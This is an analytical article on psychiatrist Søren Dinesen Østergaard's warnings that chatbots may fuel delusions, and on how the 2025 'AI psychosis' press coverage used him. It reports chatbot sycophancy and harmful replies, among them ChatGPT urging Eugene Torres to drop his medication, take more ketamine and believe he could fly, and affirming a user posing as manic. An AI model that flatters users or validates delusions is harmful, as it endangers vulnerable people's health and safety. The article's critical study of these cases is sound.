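# Søren Dinesen Østergaard as an expert source in the 2025 "AI psychosis" coverage

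## Who is Østergaard, and what did he warn of in 2023?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard (born 1980) is a Danish psychiatrist and a professor at Aarhus University. In August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published a short opinion article suggesting that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025, newspapers and magazines began to report on ChatGPT users who had developed strange and sometimes dangerous beliefs during long exchanges with it. Several writers presented Østergaard as the scientist who had predicted such cases. The press calls these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

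Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thinking. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Psychiatrists usually sort delusions by theme. Someone with a persecutory delusion believes that others are spying on them or plotting against them. Someone with a grandiose delusion believes they have a special gift or mission. Someone with a delusion of reference believes that ordinary words or events carry a private message for them. Mania is a state of abnormally elevated mood and energy, with little sleep, racing thoughts and sometimes delusions. Some psychiatrists object to the label "AI psychosis" because the press stories of 2025 are mostly about delusions, and psychosis is a broader term.

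Østergaard specializes in mood disorders. He runs a research unit on them at the university hospital in Aarhus, and he wrote his 2014 doctoral thesis on psychotic depression, an illness that combines severe low mood with delusions or hallucinations. Much of his later work concerns measurement, including machine learning on patient records. Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a recent project in which Østergaard's group trained an algorithm on the records of 24,449 Danish patients. The algorithm used more than a thousand variables, including words in clinicians' notes, to predict who would be diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. About 13% of patients flagged as high-risk later received one of the two diagnoses, compared with about 5% of those flagged as low-risk.

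Earlier in 2023, Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus, objected to calling a chatbot's false answers "hallucinations". According to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they found the word imprecise and potentially stigmatising, and preferred names for specific errors, such as "hasty generalization".

Østergaard is deputy editor of *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* and an associate editor of *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*. He published the 2023 warning in a third journal, *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, as an editorial, a short opinion article in which the author may propose a hypothesis without testing it. Journals can accept such articles quickly. *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* accepted his 2025 follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, two days after receiving it.

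### The 2023 editorial

The idea came from using the product. After experimenting with ChatGPT, Østergaard recalled in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, "my gut feeling was that their use could be risky" for people prone to delusions. He worked the feeling up into a two-page editorial, which appeared online on August 25, 2023 and in print that November. Its title is a question: *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*

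He gave two reasons for thinking the answer might be yes. One, reproduced in Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), was that the exchange is so realistic that a user easily gets the impression of a real person at the other end while knowing that there is none. Psychologists call the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. Østergaard thought it likely that this dissonance "may fuel delusions" in people with a raised tendency to psychosis. He did not explain in that passage how the strain turns into a false belief. One natural reading is that a person can relieve it by finding an explanation (somebody is in there after all, or somebody is behind it), and that a person prone to psychosis is more likely to settle on a strange one and keep it.

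The other reason was that users cannot see how the system works. Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025) quotes Østergaard as saying that the inner workings of generative AI leave "ample room for speculation" and paranoia. Because the program answers almost any question well, users may wonder who or what is answering.

Østergaard then imagined what patients might say. In his example of a delusion of reference, the patient is sure that "the chatbot is writing to me personally and specifically with a message", and adds that they are not allowed to pass it on. In his grandiose example, the patient has been up all night with the chatbot, claims to "have developed a hypothesis for carbon reduction that will save the planet", and has just emailed it to Al Gore. The sleepless night and impulsive email would also fit mania, a link Østergaard did not discuss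 explicitly until 2025. He also imagined a persecutory delusion in which a foreign intelligence agency uses the chatbot to spy on the patient. Dolan put versions of the persecutory and grandiose examples in quotation marks, but the grandiose one, a "planet-saving climate plan", is a paraphrase that omits Al Gore and the sleepless night.

The practical advice was modest. Clinicians should get to know the technology, so that they would recognise symptoms involving chatbots when patients described them.

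Østergaard had no verified cases in 2023 and presented none. The title of his 2025 follow-up includes the phrase "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", which classes the first editorial as guesswork. The editorial's key sentence is hedged with "in my opinion", "seems likely" and "may". It is also ambiguous about whether chatbots trigger delusions or worsen existing ones, a point that later became central. The editorial's title asks whether chatbots will *generate* delusions, but the sentence uses *fuel*, which can also mean worsening delusions a person already has. Østergaard has since said that the 2023 concern covered both triggering and maintaining delusions. Dolan's summary, in which the dissonance "could ignite psychosis", is stronger than the original because it settles on triggering and replaces delusions with the wider condition of psychosis.

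Østergaard's claim applied only to people prone to psychosis. In later advice to patients, he described people as vulnerable if they already had a mental illness or had a family history of severe mental illness. Warning this group is sensible, but proneness is an unclear limit on a hypothesis, because someone with no such history who develops a delusion may turn out to have been prone all along, and no test can rule this out beforehand.

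The general worry was not new either. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions and hallucinations for over a century. The *Psychology Today* columnist recalls arguing in 2016 that the internet lets anyone easily find support for a fringe belief. These precedents suggest two roles for a chatbot. It may only supply the theme of a delusion, so that a patient who would once have feared the radio now fears ChatGPT, or it may affect the belief itself. Østergaard's imagined patients could belong to either group, since a man who thinks that spies run his chatbot might otherwise have thought the same about his telephone.

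A chatbot differs from a telephone mainly in that it answers its users, and it tends to agree with and flatter them whatever they say. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises in training because developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly. Dolan credits the 2023 editorial with the point that the danger is greatest when the bot confirms far-fetched ideas. But the sentences that *Futurism* and *Psychology Today* quote from it are about realism and opacity, and Østergaard later cited his 2025 editorial for the sycophancy argument.

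### The coverage of 2025

At least one news story about a chatbot and a user's dangerous plans predates the editorial. In July 2023, *The Independent* covered the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors suggested that a chatbot from the companion app Replika had encouraged him, and in October 2023 the BBC reported on the chatbot's part in the plan. A year later, news outlets covered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that involved a chatbot.

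Discussion turned to delusions in the spring of 2025. The essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* gives a timeline. On April 25 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the same day that the model flattered users too much. On April 29 a Reddit user started a thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". On May 4 *Rolling Stone* published Miles Klee's article on people who were losing partners and relatives to what its headline called spiritual fantasies. One teacher's partner had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor, and it called him "spiral starchild".

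*Futurism* followed on June 10 with a report by Maggie Harrison Dupré, based on families' accounts and screenshots of conversations. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that he could reach secret CIA files with his mind. Dupré quoted Østergaard's editorial and asked whether people were breaking down because of ChatGPT or becoming obsessed with it because they were breaking down. She concluded that the answer was "likely somewhere in between". Three days later, The New York Times published Kashmir Hill's *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), which did not mention Østergaard. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that a group led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, gathered 17 cases that news articles had described in detail between April and the end of June.

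*The Wall Street Journal* began covering the subject in July. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the paper's series opened with Julie Jargon's profile of Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who became convinced through ChatGPT that he had made a major scientific breakthrough and was hospitalized with psychosis. In early August two of Jargon's colleagues published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations that had become publicly searchable, and found the same pattern of reinforcement in many of them. Later that month the paper reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with a history of mental illness, had killed his mother and himself after long paranoid exchanges with a ChatGPT persona he called "Bobby".

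Aarhus University gives the wrong date, June 2024, for a *Rolling Stone* story about a 35-year-old man who believed he had found a conscious being called Juliet inside ChatGPT. The New York Times identifies him as Alexander Taylor, whom police in Florida shot dead when he charged at them with a knife, and dates the Juliet conversations to March and April 2025.

*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* sees "all the hallmarks of a moral panic" in the wave of stories. The essay puts ChatGPT's daily users at 122 million, and among that many people, some will have a first psychotic episode just as they start using it, whatever it writes to them. That is a good reason not to infer from anecdotes that ChatGPT caused the episodes. It has less force against the transcripts, which show what the chatbot wrote to people who were already losing touch with reality. The essay also accepts that sycophancy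 is a real fault of these models.

### Eugene Torres

Later articles most often retold the case of Eugene Torres, which comes from Hill's report. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT since 2024 for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a digital copy run by a powerful computer. ChatGPT asked whether he had ever felt reality glitch. Torres replied that he hadn't really, but that he sensed a wrongness about the world. ChatGPT's answers grew longer and more rapturous, and it soon called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others.

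Over the next week, Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by unplugging his mind from it. When he told ChatGPT which drugs he took, it advised him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and spend little time with other people. He complied. He asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, and ChatGPT replied that if he truly believed, he would not fall. He estimated that he chatted for up to 16 hours a day, and the transcript of that week runs to more than 2,000 pages. About five days in, he wrote that a message urging him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished, which ChatGPT explained away as part of the plot.

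When Torres finally accused ChatGPT of lying, it "confessed", said it had done the same to 12 other people, and gave him a new mission to expose it. He believed that too. Dolan wrote that Torres "ultimately stepped back", but the New York Times story ends with Torres still using ChatGPT, convinced that it is sentient and that he must stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected on the day the article appeared. He wrote that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed the delusions but "zero evidence" that it caused them. He argued that a man with prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine did not sound stable to begin with, and that Torres had brought up the simulation himself. Gruber is right that the article cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT, but his two supporting points are weaker. Hill does not report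 that the ketamine was prescribed, and Torres and his mother both told her that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. Simulation theory is also a fairly common topic of conversation, and Torres at first discussed it without claiming to live in a simulation.

The drugs complicate the case more than Gruber suggested. Ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and Torres took more of it while stopping two other medicines. But he did so on ChatGPT's advice, so the chatbot contributed to the harm even if the drugs caused much of it.

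Torres's case partly matches the 2023 editorial. It has the grandiose theme and the opacity, since Torres thought ChatGPT was a search engine with superhuman knowledge and did not know that it flattered its users or made things up. The dissonance of talking to something that seems like a person is harder to find, at least early on, because he began by treating ChatGPT as a tool. The published account does not contain enough information to determine whether he was "prone to psychosis" in Østergaard's sense.

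## What did his 2025 editorials add?

Østergaard returned to the subject in August 2025 with *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, and later that year with an editorial on mania in *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*. His 2023 piece had focused on how realistic and opaque chatbots are. The main change in 2025 was that he put most of the blame on sycophancy. Neither 2025 editorial reports a study of patients.

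### Emails, page views and the April update

His new evidence was mostly correspondence. Dolan reports that after 2023 Østergaard began to receive emails from chatbot users, relatives and journalists, who described very long sessions in which an unusual idea became a false conviction. Relatives wrote especially often, according to Aarhus University. Neither Dolan nor the university gives the number of emails. People who write to a psychiatrist with a published theory about chatbots have usually already decided that a chatbot was involved, and a journalist's email may describe a case that others have also reported.

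He also noted that monthly views of his 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, Østergaard saw a dramatic increase in reported cases from April and considered OpenAI's April 25 update to GPT-4o a clear turning point.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with that update. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive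 actions".

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. Users who tried the model liked it, and the company released it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, drawing on New York Times reporting, gives a harsher account, in which the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic and managers approved it anyway because users came back to it more often. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

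The update is a poor explanation for the page views because they jumped after it was gone. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, tried to curb the flattery with new instructions to the model on Sunday night, and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Users had the update for less than a week. Press attention is a better explanation. The *Rolling Stone* and *Futurism* stories came out in May and June, and *Futurism* quoted the 2023 editorial, so some of the new readers were presumably journalists and people who had read their articles. The page views are also few compared with ChatGPT's 5.24 billion visits in May, a figure Managed Healthcare Executive quotes from a paper by Morrin's group. A single popular link could bring a journal article a thousand extra readers.

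The timing of the best-documented cases does not match those few days either. Alexander Taylor's conversations with "Juliet" took place in March and April, and Eugene Torres did not ask about simulation theory until May. OpenAI received one of the first signs in March, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report syndicated in The Star. Altman and other company leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

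A weaker claim may still be true, namely that GPT-4o had flattered users too much for months and the April update only made the fault obvious. The version that OpenAI restored dated from March and, as The Decoder notes, had its own problems with sycophancy. To test this claim, researchers would need to know when each patient's delusion began and how many people were using ChatGPT at the time, so they could compare the rate of new cases under each version of the model. A tally of press cases like the one by Morrin's group can't provide that comparison, because the articles date from the months when journalists had just started looking for such cases.

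### How agreement could feed a delusion

Østergaard's explanation starts with sycophancy, which he told Aarhus University was a result of training with user feedback. Suppose a user prone to psychosis mentions a slightly odd belief and the chatbot agrees. The user returns with a bolder version, the chatbot agrees again, and over many rounds the belief may grow into a delusion. A friend or relative would normally object, but these conversations happen in private. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, Østergaard wrote that users may perceive chatbots as "belief-confirmers" that operate "in an isolated environment without corrections from social interactions with other humans". He also thought that people prone to delusions might treat the chatbot as a person and trust it too much, which keeps a little of the 2023 argument about realism.

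Dolan reports that Østergaard compared this process with Bayesian accounts of psychosis. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. The size of each revision depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. According to the accounts Østergaard had in mind, people with psychosis give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it.

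An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine. A man thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a radio station played a song as a message to him. He tells a chatbot, and it replies that the timing is remarkable. If he assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, he should double his odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Five such replies take him to 63%, and ten take him to 98%. He has done the arithmetic correctly, but from a false assumption. A chatbot that agrees with everyone gives him no information, so he should still be at 5%.

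Now suppose that after every chat his sister tells him it was just a song. If he gives her doubts as much weight as the chatbot's agreement, the two cancel out and he stays at 5%. If he gives them less weight, as the Bayesian accounts would predict, and each objection cuts his odds by a fifth, he reaches 85% after ten rounds. If he stops speaking to her, he reaches 98%, as before.

Nothing in this example depends on illness until the sister appears. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a simulation. The simulated user is a perfect Bayesian reasoner who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief. Sometimes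 the chatbot gives the evidence that best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes it always does the latter.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Each piece of evidence changed the odds by a factor of 1.5, so users reached that certainty once they had received a dozen more answers for the false claim than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher when one answer in ten was sycophantic. When every answer was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the false claim and the other half of the truth, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user voiced first. The researchers cite an estimate that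 leading models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time.

They also tried two remedies. Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. For example, if a new study finds no link between vaccines and autism on the same day that a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, the chatbot can truthfully report only the reaction. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem.

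The simulation shows that Østergaard's mechanism is coherent. It also suggests that the danger may extend beyond the people he was worried about, because the simulated user has no tendency to psychosis. But it leaves out the resistance to evidence that is part of what makes a belief a delusion. The simulated user reasons perfectly, so even when she is 99% sure of something false, enough good evidence will change her mind. She also hears only from the chatbot, while most real users have other people around them. Constant agreement can explain how a person becomes confident of something false, but explaining why the belief then resists correction requires something more, such as the tendency to discount the sister.

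In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that sycophancy may act together with two other chatbot behaviours: mirroring the user's language and producing highly personal content. They argue that a chatbot with all three may help create a user's delusion, whereas older technologies only appeared in delusions. They offer this as a framework for research, not as an established finding.

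### The research he asked for

Østergaard wrote in August that researchers should urgently test the hypothesis and that, "if it is indeed true", society may face "a substantial public (mental) health problem". The Decoder went further, reporting that he believed events had confirmed his warnings. He may well have thought so privately. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it.

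He proposed three kinds of study. In the first, clinicians would publish case reports, with their patients' consent, on delusions that emerged or worsened during chatbot use. These reports would include a professional's examination of the patient, which the press stories mostly lack. A psychiatrist who had seen Torres that May could have asked when his symptoms began, whether he had ever had milder episodes, and how much of his state was due to ketamine. Even a thorough case report cannot show what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot.

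Østergaard also wanted researchers to interview patients at length about what their chatbot conversations had been like. He expected the interviews to produce ideas about mechanisms, which other studies could test. The interviews would depend on the memories of people who had been unwell at the time, so it would help to read the chat logs too.

His most ambitious proposal was to run experiments in which volunteers talk to chatbots while researchers measure their thoughts, mood and brain activity. Dolan adds that the researchers would vary how readily the chatbot agrees. This would test the mechanism most directly, especially if volunteers were randomly assigned to the more or less agreeable version. But no ethics committee is likely to let researchers try to induce a delusion in a vulnerable person. Researchers would have to look for smaller effects, such as greater confidence in an odd idea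 after an hour of chatting, and it would remain uncertain whether such effects grow into delusions over weeks of use.

None of these studies would show how common the problem is. Measuring that would take data on many patients, preferably including some who do not use chatbots. Østergaard's group later took a step toward this by searching the health records of nearly 54,000 patients, as Aarhus University's *New research* reports.

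### Mania

In *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*, Østergaard extended the hypothesis to mania. He thought, based on the descriptions, that some of the people in the press stories may have been manic and that reporters had concentrated on their delusions. He suggested that chatbots affect mania differently, by reinforcing mood and energy more than false beliefs.

He listed four ways this could happen. A chatbot may boost a user's elation and self-esteem. It may keep pace with racing thoughts, since it answers at once and follows any change of subject. It may encourage the heightened sexual interest that can accompany mania. And because it is available all night, the user may lose sleep. Østergaard likened the overall effect to emotion contagion, in which people catch one another's moods, but with a chatbot in place of one person.

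To try the idea out, he opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and wrote as someone who was at least hypomanic, or mildly manic. By its third reply, ChatGPT was telling him "You've absolutely earned that thrill" and asking how he planned to celebrate. When his thoughts jumped about, it called his creative momentum "gold" and asked for idea number one. When he said he was flirting with a waitress during a family dinner, it drafted a text telling her that she had "stepped into something electric". It also named his "astro-crypto" company AETHERIUM and wrote a pitch for a currency whose value would respond to the positions of the planets. He did not directly test the effect on sleep, but he judged that ChatGPT could have kept the conversation going through the night.

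Østergaard acknowledged that he had held only one conversation, "to prove a point", and might have led the chatbot on. He still thought it "more likely than unlikely" that people with bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania typically occurs, would get similar replies.

The test has two further weaknesses. First, he had nothing to compare the replies with. Congratulations are a normal response to someone who reports a good week, and ChatGPT had only his words to go on. If he had also posed as a cheerful but healthy user, he could have seen whether ChatGPT responded differently. Second, he played a man who was already hypomanic, so the replies bear only on whether a chatbot might prolong or worsen an episode, not on whether it can start one. Mania makes people talkative and sleepless, so someone at the start of an episode might well turn to a chatbot at night. Heavy use would then be an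 early symptom rather than the cause, though the chatbot could still prolong the illness.

At the end Østergaard stopped pretending and asked ChatGPT what it would think if he had written the whole exchange to prove that chatbots can be risky for people prone to mental disorder. ChatGPT replied that it could see the problem and listed four risks, including the reinforcement of grandiose thinking and emotional dependency. He thought the answer "clearly on point", although he also noticed some flattery in it. The answer made him wonder whether a chatbot could run such an analysis in the background, unprompted, and adjust its tone. He had suggested something similar in August, when, according to Dolan, he urged developers to build in safeguards that would detect signs of psychosis, such as talk of hidden messages, and steer the user towards help.

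The reply is weak evidence that this would work. Østergaard had already told ChatGPT what the problem was, and a chatbot that had accepted the idea of astrological money would probably accept his explanation too. A useful safeguard would have to recognise mania from the earlier messages alone.

### Testing before release

Østergaard thought patients and governments should act without waiting for the research. He asked psychiatric services to include a warning about chatbots in the information they give patients and relatives, and he called for laws requiring chatbots to pass "psychological safety tests" before release. The laws need more evidence than the warning, because a warning would do little harm if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong, whereas a legal barrier to release would affect every user. Østergaard did not specify what the tests should measure or what result would count as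 a pass.

He urged haste because he thought that, with social media, both awareness of the harm to mental health and the political response came "way too late". Chatbots had already spread widely by the time he wrote. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. A law of the kind he wanted would mainly apply to new versions of products that people already rely on.

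The April update shows that new versions can matter, and it is probably the best argument for Østergaard's proposal. The safety checks that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and trials that measured whether people liked the model were bound to miss a fault that people liked. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to hold back a model over problems with its behaviour, even when user trials looked good. That is close to what Østergaard asked for, except that OpenAI sets the standard and judges whether its own models meet it.

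Researchers have since shown that outsiders can build such tests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a benchmark by Yeung and colleagues, who simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and evaluated the replies of several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and were especially likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. A regulator could repeat such a test on every new model, but it would measure only what a chatbot writes. The regulator would also need to know how such replies affect patients to decide how bad a score should keep a model off the market.

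## What did he tell journalists, and how did they use him?

Most English-language articles that cited Østergaard in 2025 drew on his editorials, and their writers gave no sign of having spoken to him. He gave his fullest statement that year to his own university's press office. His earliest known direct comments to an American outlet appeared in *Fortune* in March 2026.

### Interviews and quotations

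Maggie Harrison Dupré's June 2025 report for *Futurism* quoted the 2023 editorial. In August, Dolan and The Decoder summarized the new editorial. Dolan also quoted a remark that Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had made to *Futurism* about companies' incentive to keep users online. Dolan may therefore have interviewed neither Østergaard nor Vasan.

The big American newspapers do not seem to have quoted him. Kashmir Hill's New York Times report on Eugene Torres did not mention him, and no interview with him in The Washington Post has been found. On December 27, 2025, The Wall Street Journal cited the Danish health-record study that Østergaard led, but it quoted other psychiatrists and did not name him or mention his prediction.

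In Denmark, the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* covered his views in a podcast. Aarhus University mentions the podcast at the end of a press release, but gives no title or date and does not make clear whether Østergaard took part. Danish-language searches found no similar coverage by the broadcasters DR and TV 2 or the newspapers *Politiken* and *Berlingske*. This is weak evidence that they did not cover his views, since search engines cover broadcasts and paywalled articles poorly.

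Journalists returned to him in February 2026, when *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* published the health-record study and the university issued another press release. Harrison Dupré's *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* quoted the release and identified it as the source. In March, Gioino's *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (2026) combined sentences from the release with remarks Østergaard had made to *Fortune*.

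Gioino marked Østergaard's direct remarks with "told Fortune". The other quotations are harder to trace, because Gioino attributed one sentence from the press release to Østergaard "in the study" and introduced another as something he "wrote". Readers could easily take both for passages from a scientific paper, which other scientists usually review before publication. A researcher can speak more freely in a press release.

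### What he said

In the 2025 press release, Østergaard said he was "quite certain" of a causal link but called his untested opinion "quite uninteresting". Dolan, The Decoder, Harrison Dupré and Gioino quoted neither remark. Later in the release he was more cautious, telling Aarhus University that nobody could be completely certain of a causal link but that "many indicators" pointed to one.

He was also more restrained about the danger than much of the coverage. The press office had retold the stories of Alexander Taylor and Stein-Erik Soelberg, both of which ended in deaths. Østergaard thought these were probably the most extreme cases in the press, and said the consequences are "very, very rarely that severe". He added that many more accounts described less serious delusions in which a chatbot seemed to have played a significant role.

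He gave no figures for either claim. His claim about deaths is easy to believe, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week and frequent deaths would have been hard to miss. His claim about milder cases depends on how reliable the accounts are, and clinicians had not checked most of them.

He considered stricter safety requirements for the companies just as urgent as the research, and said, "Right now, it's the Wild West". That was a fair description of general-purpose chatbots, at least with regard to the psychological testing he wanted. Illinois passed a law against AI therapy in August 2025, but it dealt with therapists and therapy services, and Torres had been using an ordinary chatbot. A Chinese proposal that December came closer to Østergaard's idea because it would require annual safety tests and audits of chatbot services with more than a million users.

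By February 2026 he had some data, and his advice became firmer. He still wanted more research on causation, Harrison Dupré reported, but argued that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness. That group is narrower than the people "prone to psychosis" he wrote about in 2023, many of whom have no diagnosis. His claim is also about risk, and a doctor can reasonably advise caution before anyone has proved the cause.

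He feared that the problem was "more common than most people think" and called the cases in his study "the tip of the iceberg", since his team could find only what clinicians had written down. That is a good reason to think the study missed some cases, but it doesn't show how many. The study would also have missed patients whom chatbots had helped, who had even less reason to mention chatbots to a psychiatrist.

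His direct remarks to *Fortune* were short. He told Gioino that "the combination appears to be quite toxic for some users", apparently meaning constant validation and long hours of use. He also encouraged colleagues to ask patients about their chatbot use and its consequences, and repeated his 2023 advice that clinicians should know the technology because they would otherwise struggle to ask relevant questions.

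Gioino's paraphrases go beyond these remarks. According to the article, Østergaard warned that chatbots "are designed to target those most vulnerable". None of the quotations supports this, and it contradicts his own explanation that training on user feedback had left chatbots with an "unfortunate tendency" to praise. A company may be careless about such a fault, or even profit from it, without aiming it at people who are ill.

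Gioino also wrongly presented Østergaard as agreeing with the psychiatrist Thomas Insel. Insel told *Fortune* that nobody knows how many people chatbots have helped, and wondered whether their popularity was an indictment of the mental health system. Gioino wrote that the Danish researchers were partly "in alignment" with Insel, and then quoted Østergaard's remark about the iceberg. But that remark was about harm, while Insel was talking about benefits that might have gone unnoticed.

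Harrison Dupré used him more carefully. She paired his call for caution with the lawsuit of John Jacquez, a Californian with schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of mania or depression. Jacquez told her that he "never would've touched the program" if someone had warned him that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions. Østergaard wanted psychiatric services to warn patients like him. The article also mentions people with no history of serious mental illness, about whom a study of psychiatric patients provides no evidence.

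### "This scientist predicted AI-induced delusions"

Journalists credited Østergaard with a prediction, most clearly in the headline of Dolan's article on August 7, 2025, which read in part "this scientist predicted AI-induced delusions" and added that two years later "it appears he was right". In the article, Dolan called the hypothesis "uncomfortably prescient". The Decoder reported the same month that a mostly theoretical concern "has now become a reality". The university's press office wrote more modestly that Østergaard was "among the first to spot the potential risks". In 2026, Harrison Dupré used the word "predicted", and the Canadian broadcaster CBC covered the prediction in a podcast.

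There is some truth to this. Østergaard wrote about the right technology about 20 months before the wave of news stories, and some of his imagined patients resemble people in them. One, who stays up all night with a chatbot and emerges with a plan to save the planet, is similar to Jacob Irwin, with his supposed scientific breakthrough.

But reports of such people do not show that the hypothesis was right. ChatGPT had so many users that some would have become psychotic even if it harmed nobody, so a psychiatrist who predicted such cases in 2023 would have been correct either way. A stricter test would be whether delusions became more frequent or more severe, but Østergaard had offered no figure or date to check.

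Hindsight also makes Østergaard's warning look more prescient. Many people warned about many different dangers after ChatGPT's release. A reporter looking in 2025 for someone who foresaw delusions will find Østergaard, who wrote about them, and will have no reason to mention the warnings that came to nothing.

Retelling then made the prediction sound more precise than it had been. An online encyclopedia's biography of Østergaard now copies word for word the sentence in which Dolan credited the 2023 editorial with the point about chatbots confirming far-fetched ideas, but its footnote cites the editorial instead of Dolan. A reader who trusts the footnote will conclude that Østergaard had identified sycophancy as the danger two years before the April update.

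By early 2026, journalists were identifying him by the prediction. Dolan (2026), in *The scientist who predicted AI psychosis has issued another dire warning*, described a letter that Østergaard had published in January in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, the journal he helps to edit. The letter, which is unrelated to psychosis, is about "cognitive debt", the idea that people who leave their writing and reasoning to AI lose the ability to do it themselves.

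Østergaard was replying to Soichiro Matsubara, a professor who had worried that chatbots would harm young doctors' writing and their relationships with mentors. Østergaard extended the worry to scientific reasoning in general, arguing that people learn to reason through tedious practice. He doubted that the scientists behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, would necessarily have got so far if a chatbot had done their thinking when they were young.

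His main evidence was a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity, even when they later wrote without it. He also cited a DR report about a high-school student who was expelled after using ChatGPT for about 150 assignments.

Being right about delusions would not make Østergaard right about essays, which are a subject for research on learning. Dolan nevertheless linked the two, writing near the end that Østergaard "was correct" about psychiatric patients and that his new concern might prove more widespread. Six months earlier, Østergaard had only appeared to be right. Dolan supported the firmer verdict by mentioning that clinicians and journalists had documented cases like those Østergaard feared, but he did not discuss the health-record study, which came out that same month.

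### How an opinion became a finding

Several journalists also described his editorials as studies. The Decoder called the August 2025 editorial a "study", and Gioino called the 2023 editorial a "study which found" that chatbots may cause a cognitive dissonance that fuels delusions. Gioino quoted the 2023 editorial accurately, including the word "may", but it was an opinion article and reported no findings.

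The mistake matters more in 2026 than it would have a year earlier, because by then there was a real study. Østergaard had proposed a hypothesis in 2023 and later led a study that he thought supported it. Gioino wrote that the new work "builds on" the 2023 study, so readers of *Fortune* would think that two investigations had reached similar results. Testing one's own hypothesis is normal in science, but there was still only one piece of evidence, and it was collected by someone who already expected the answer.

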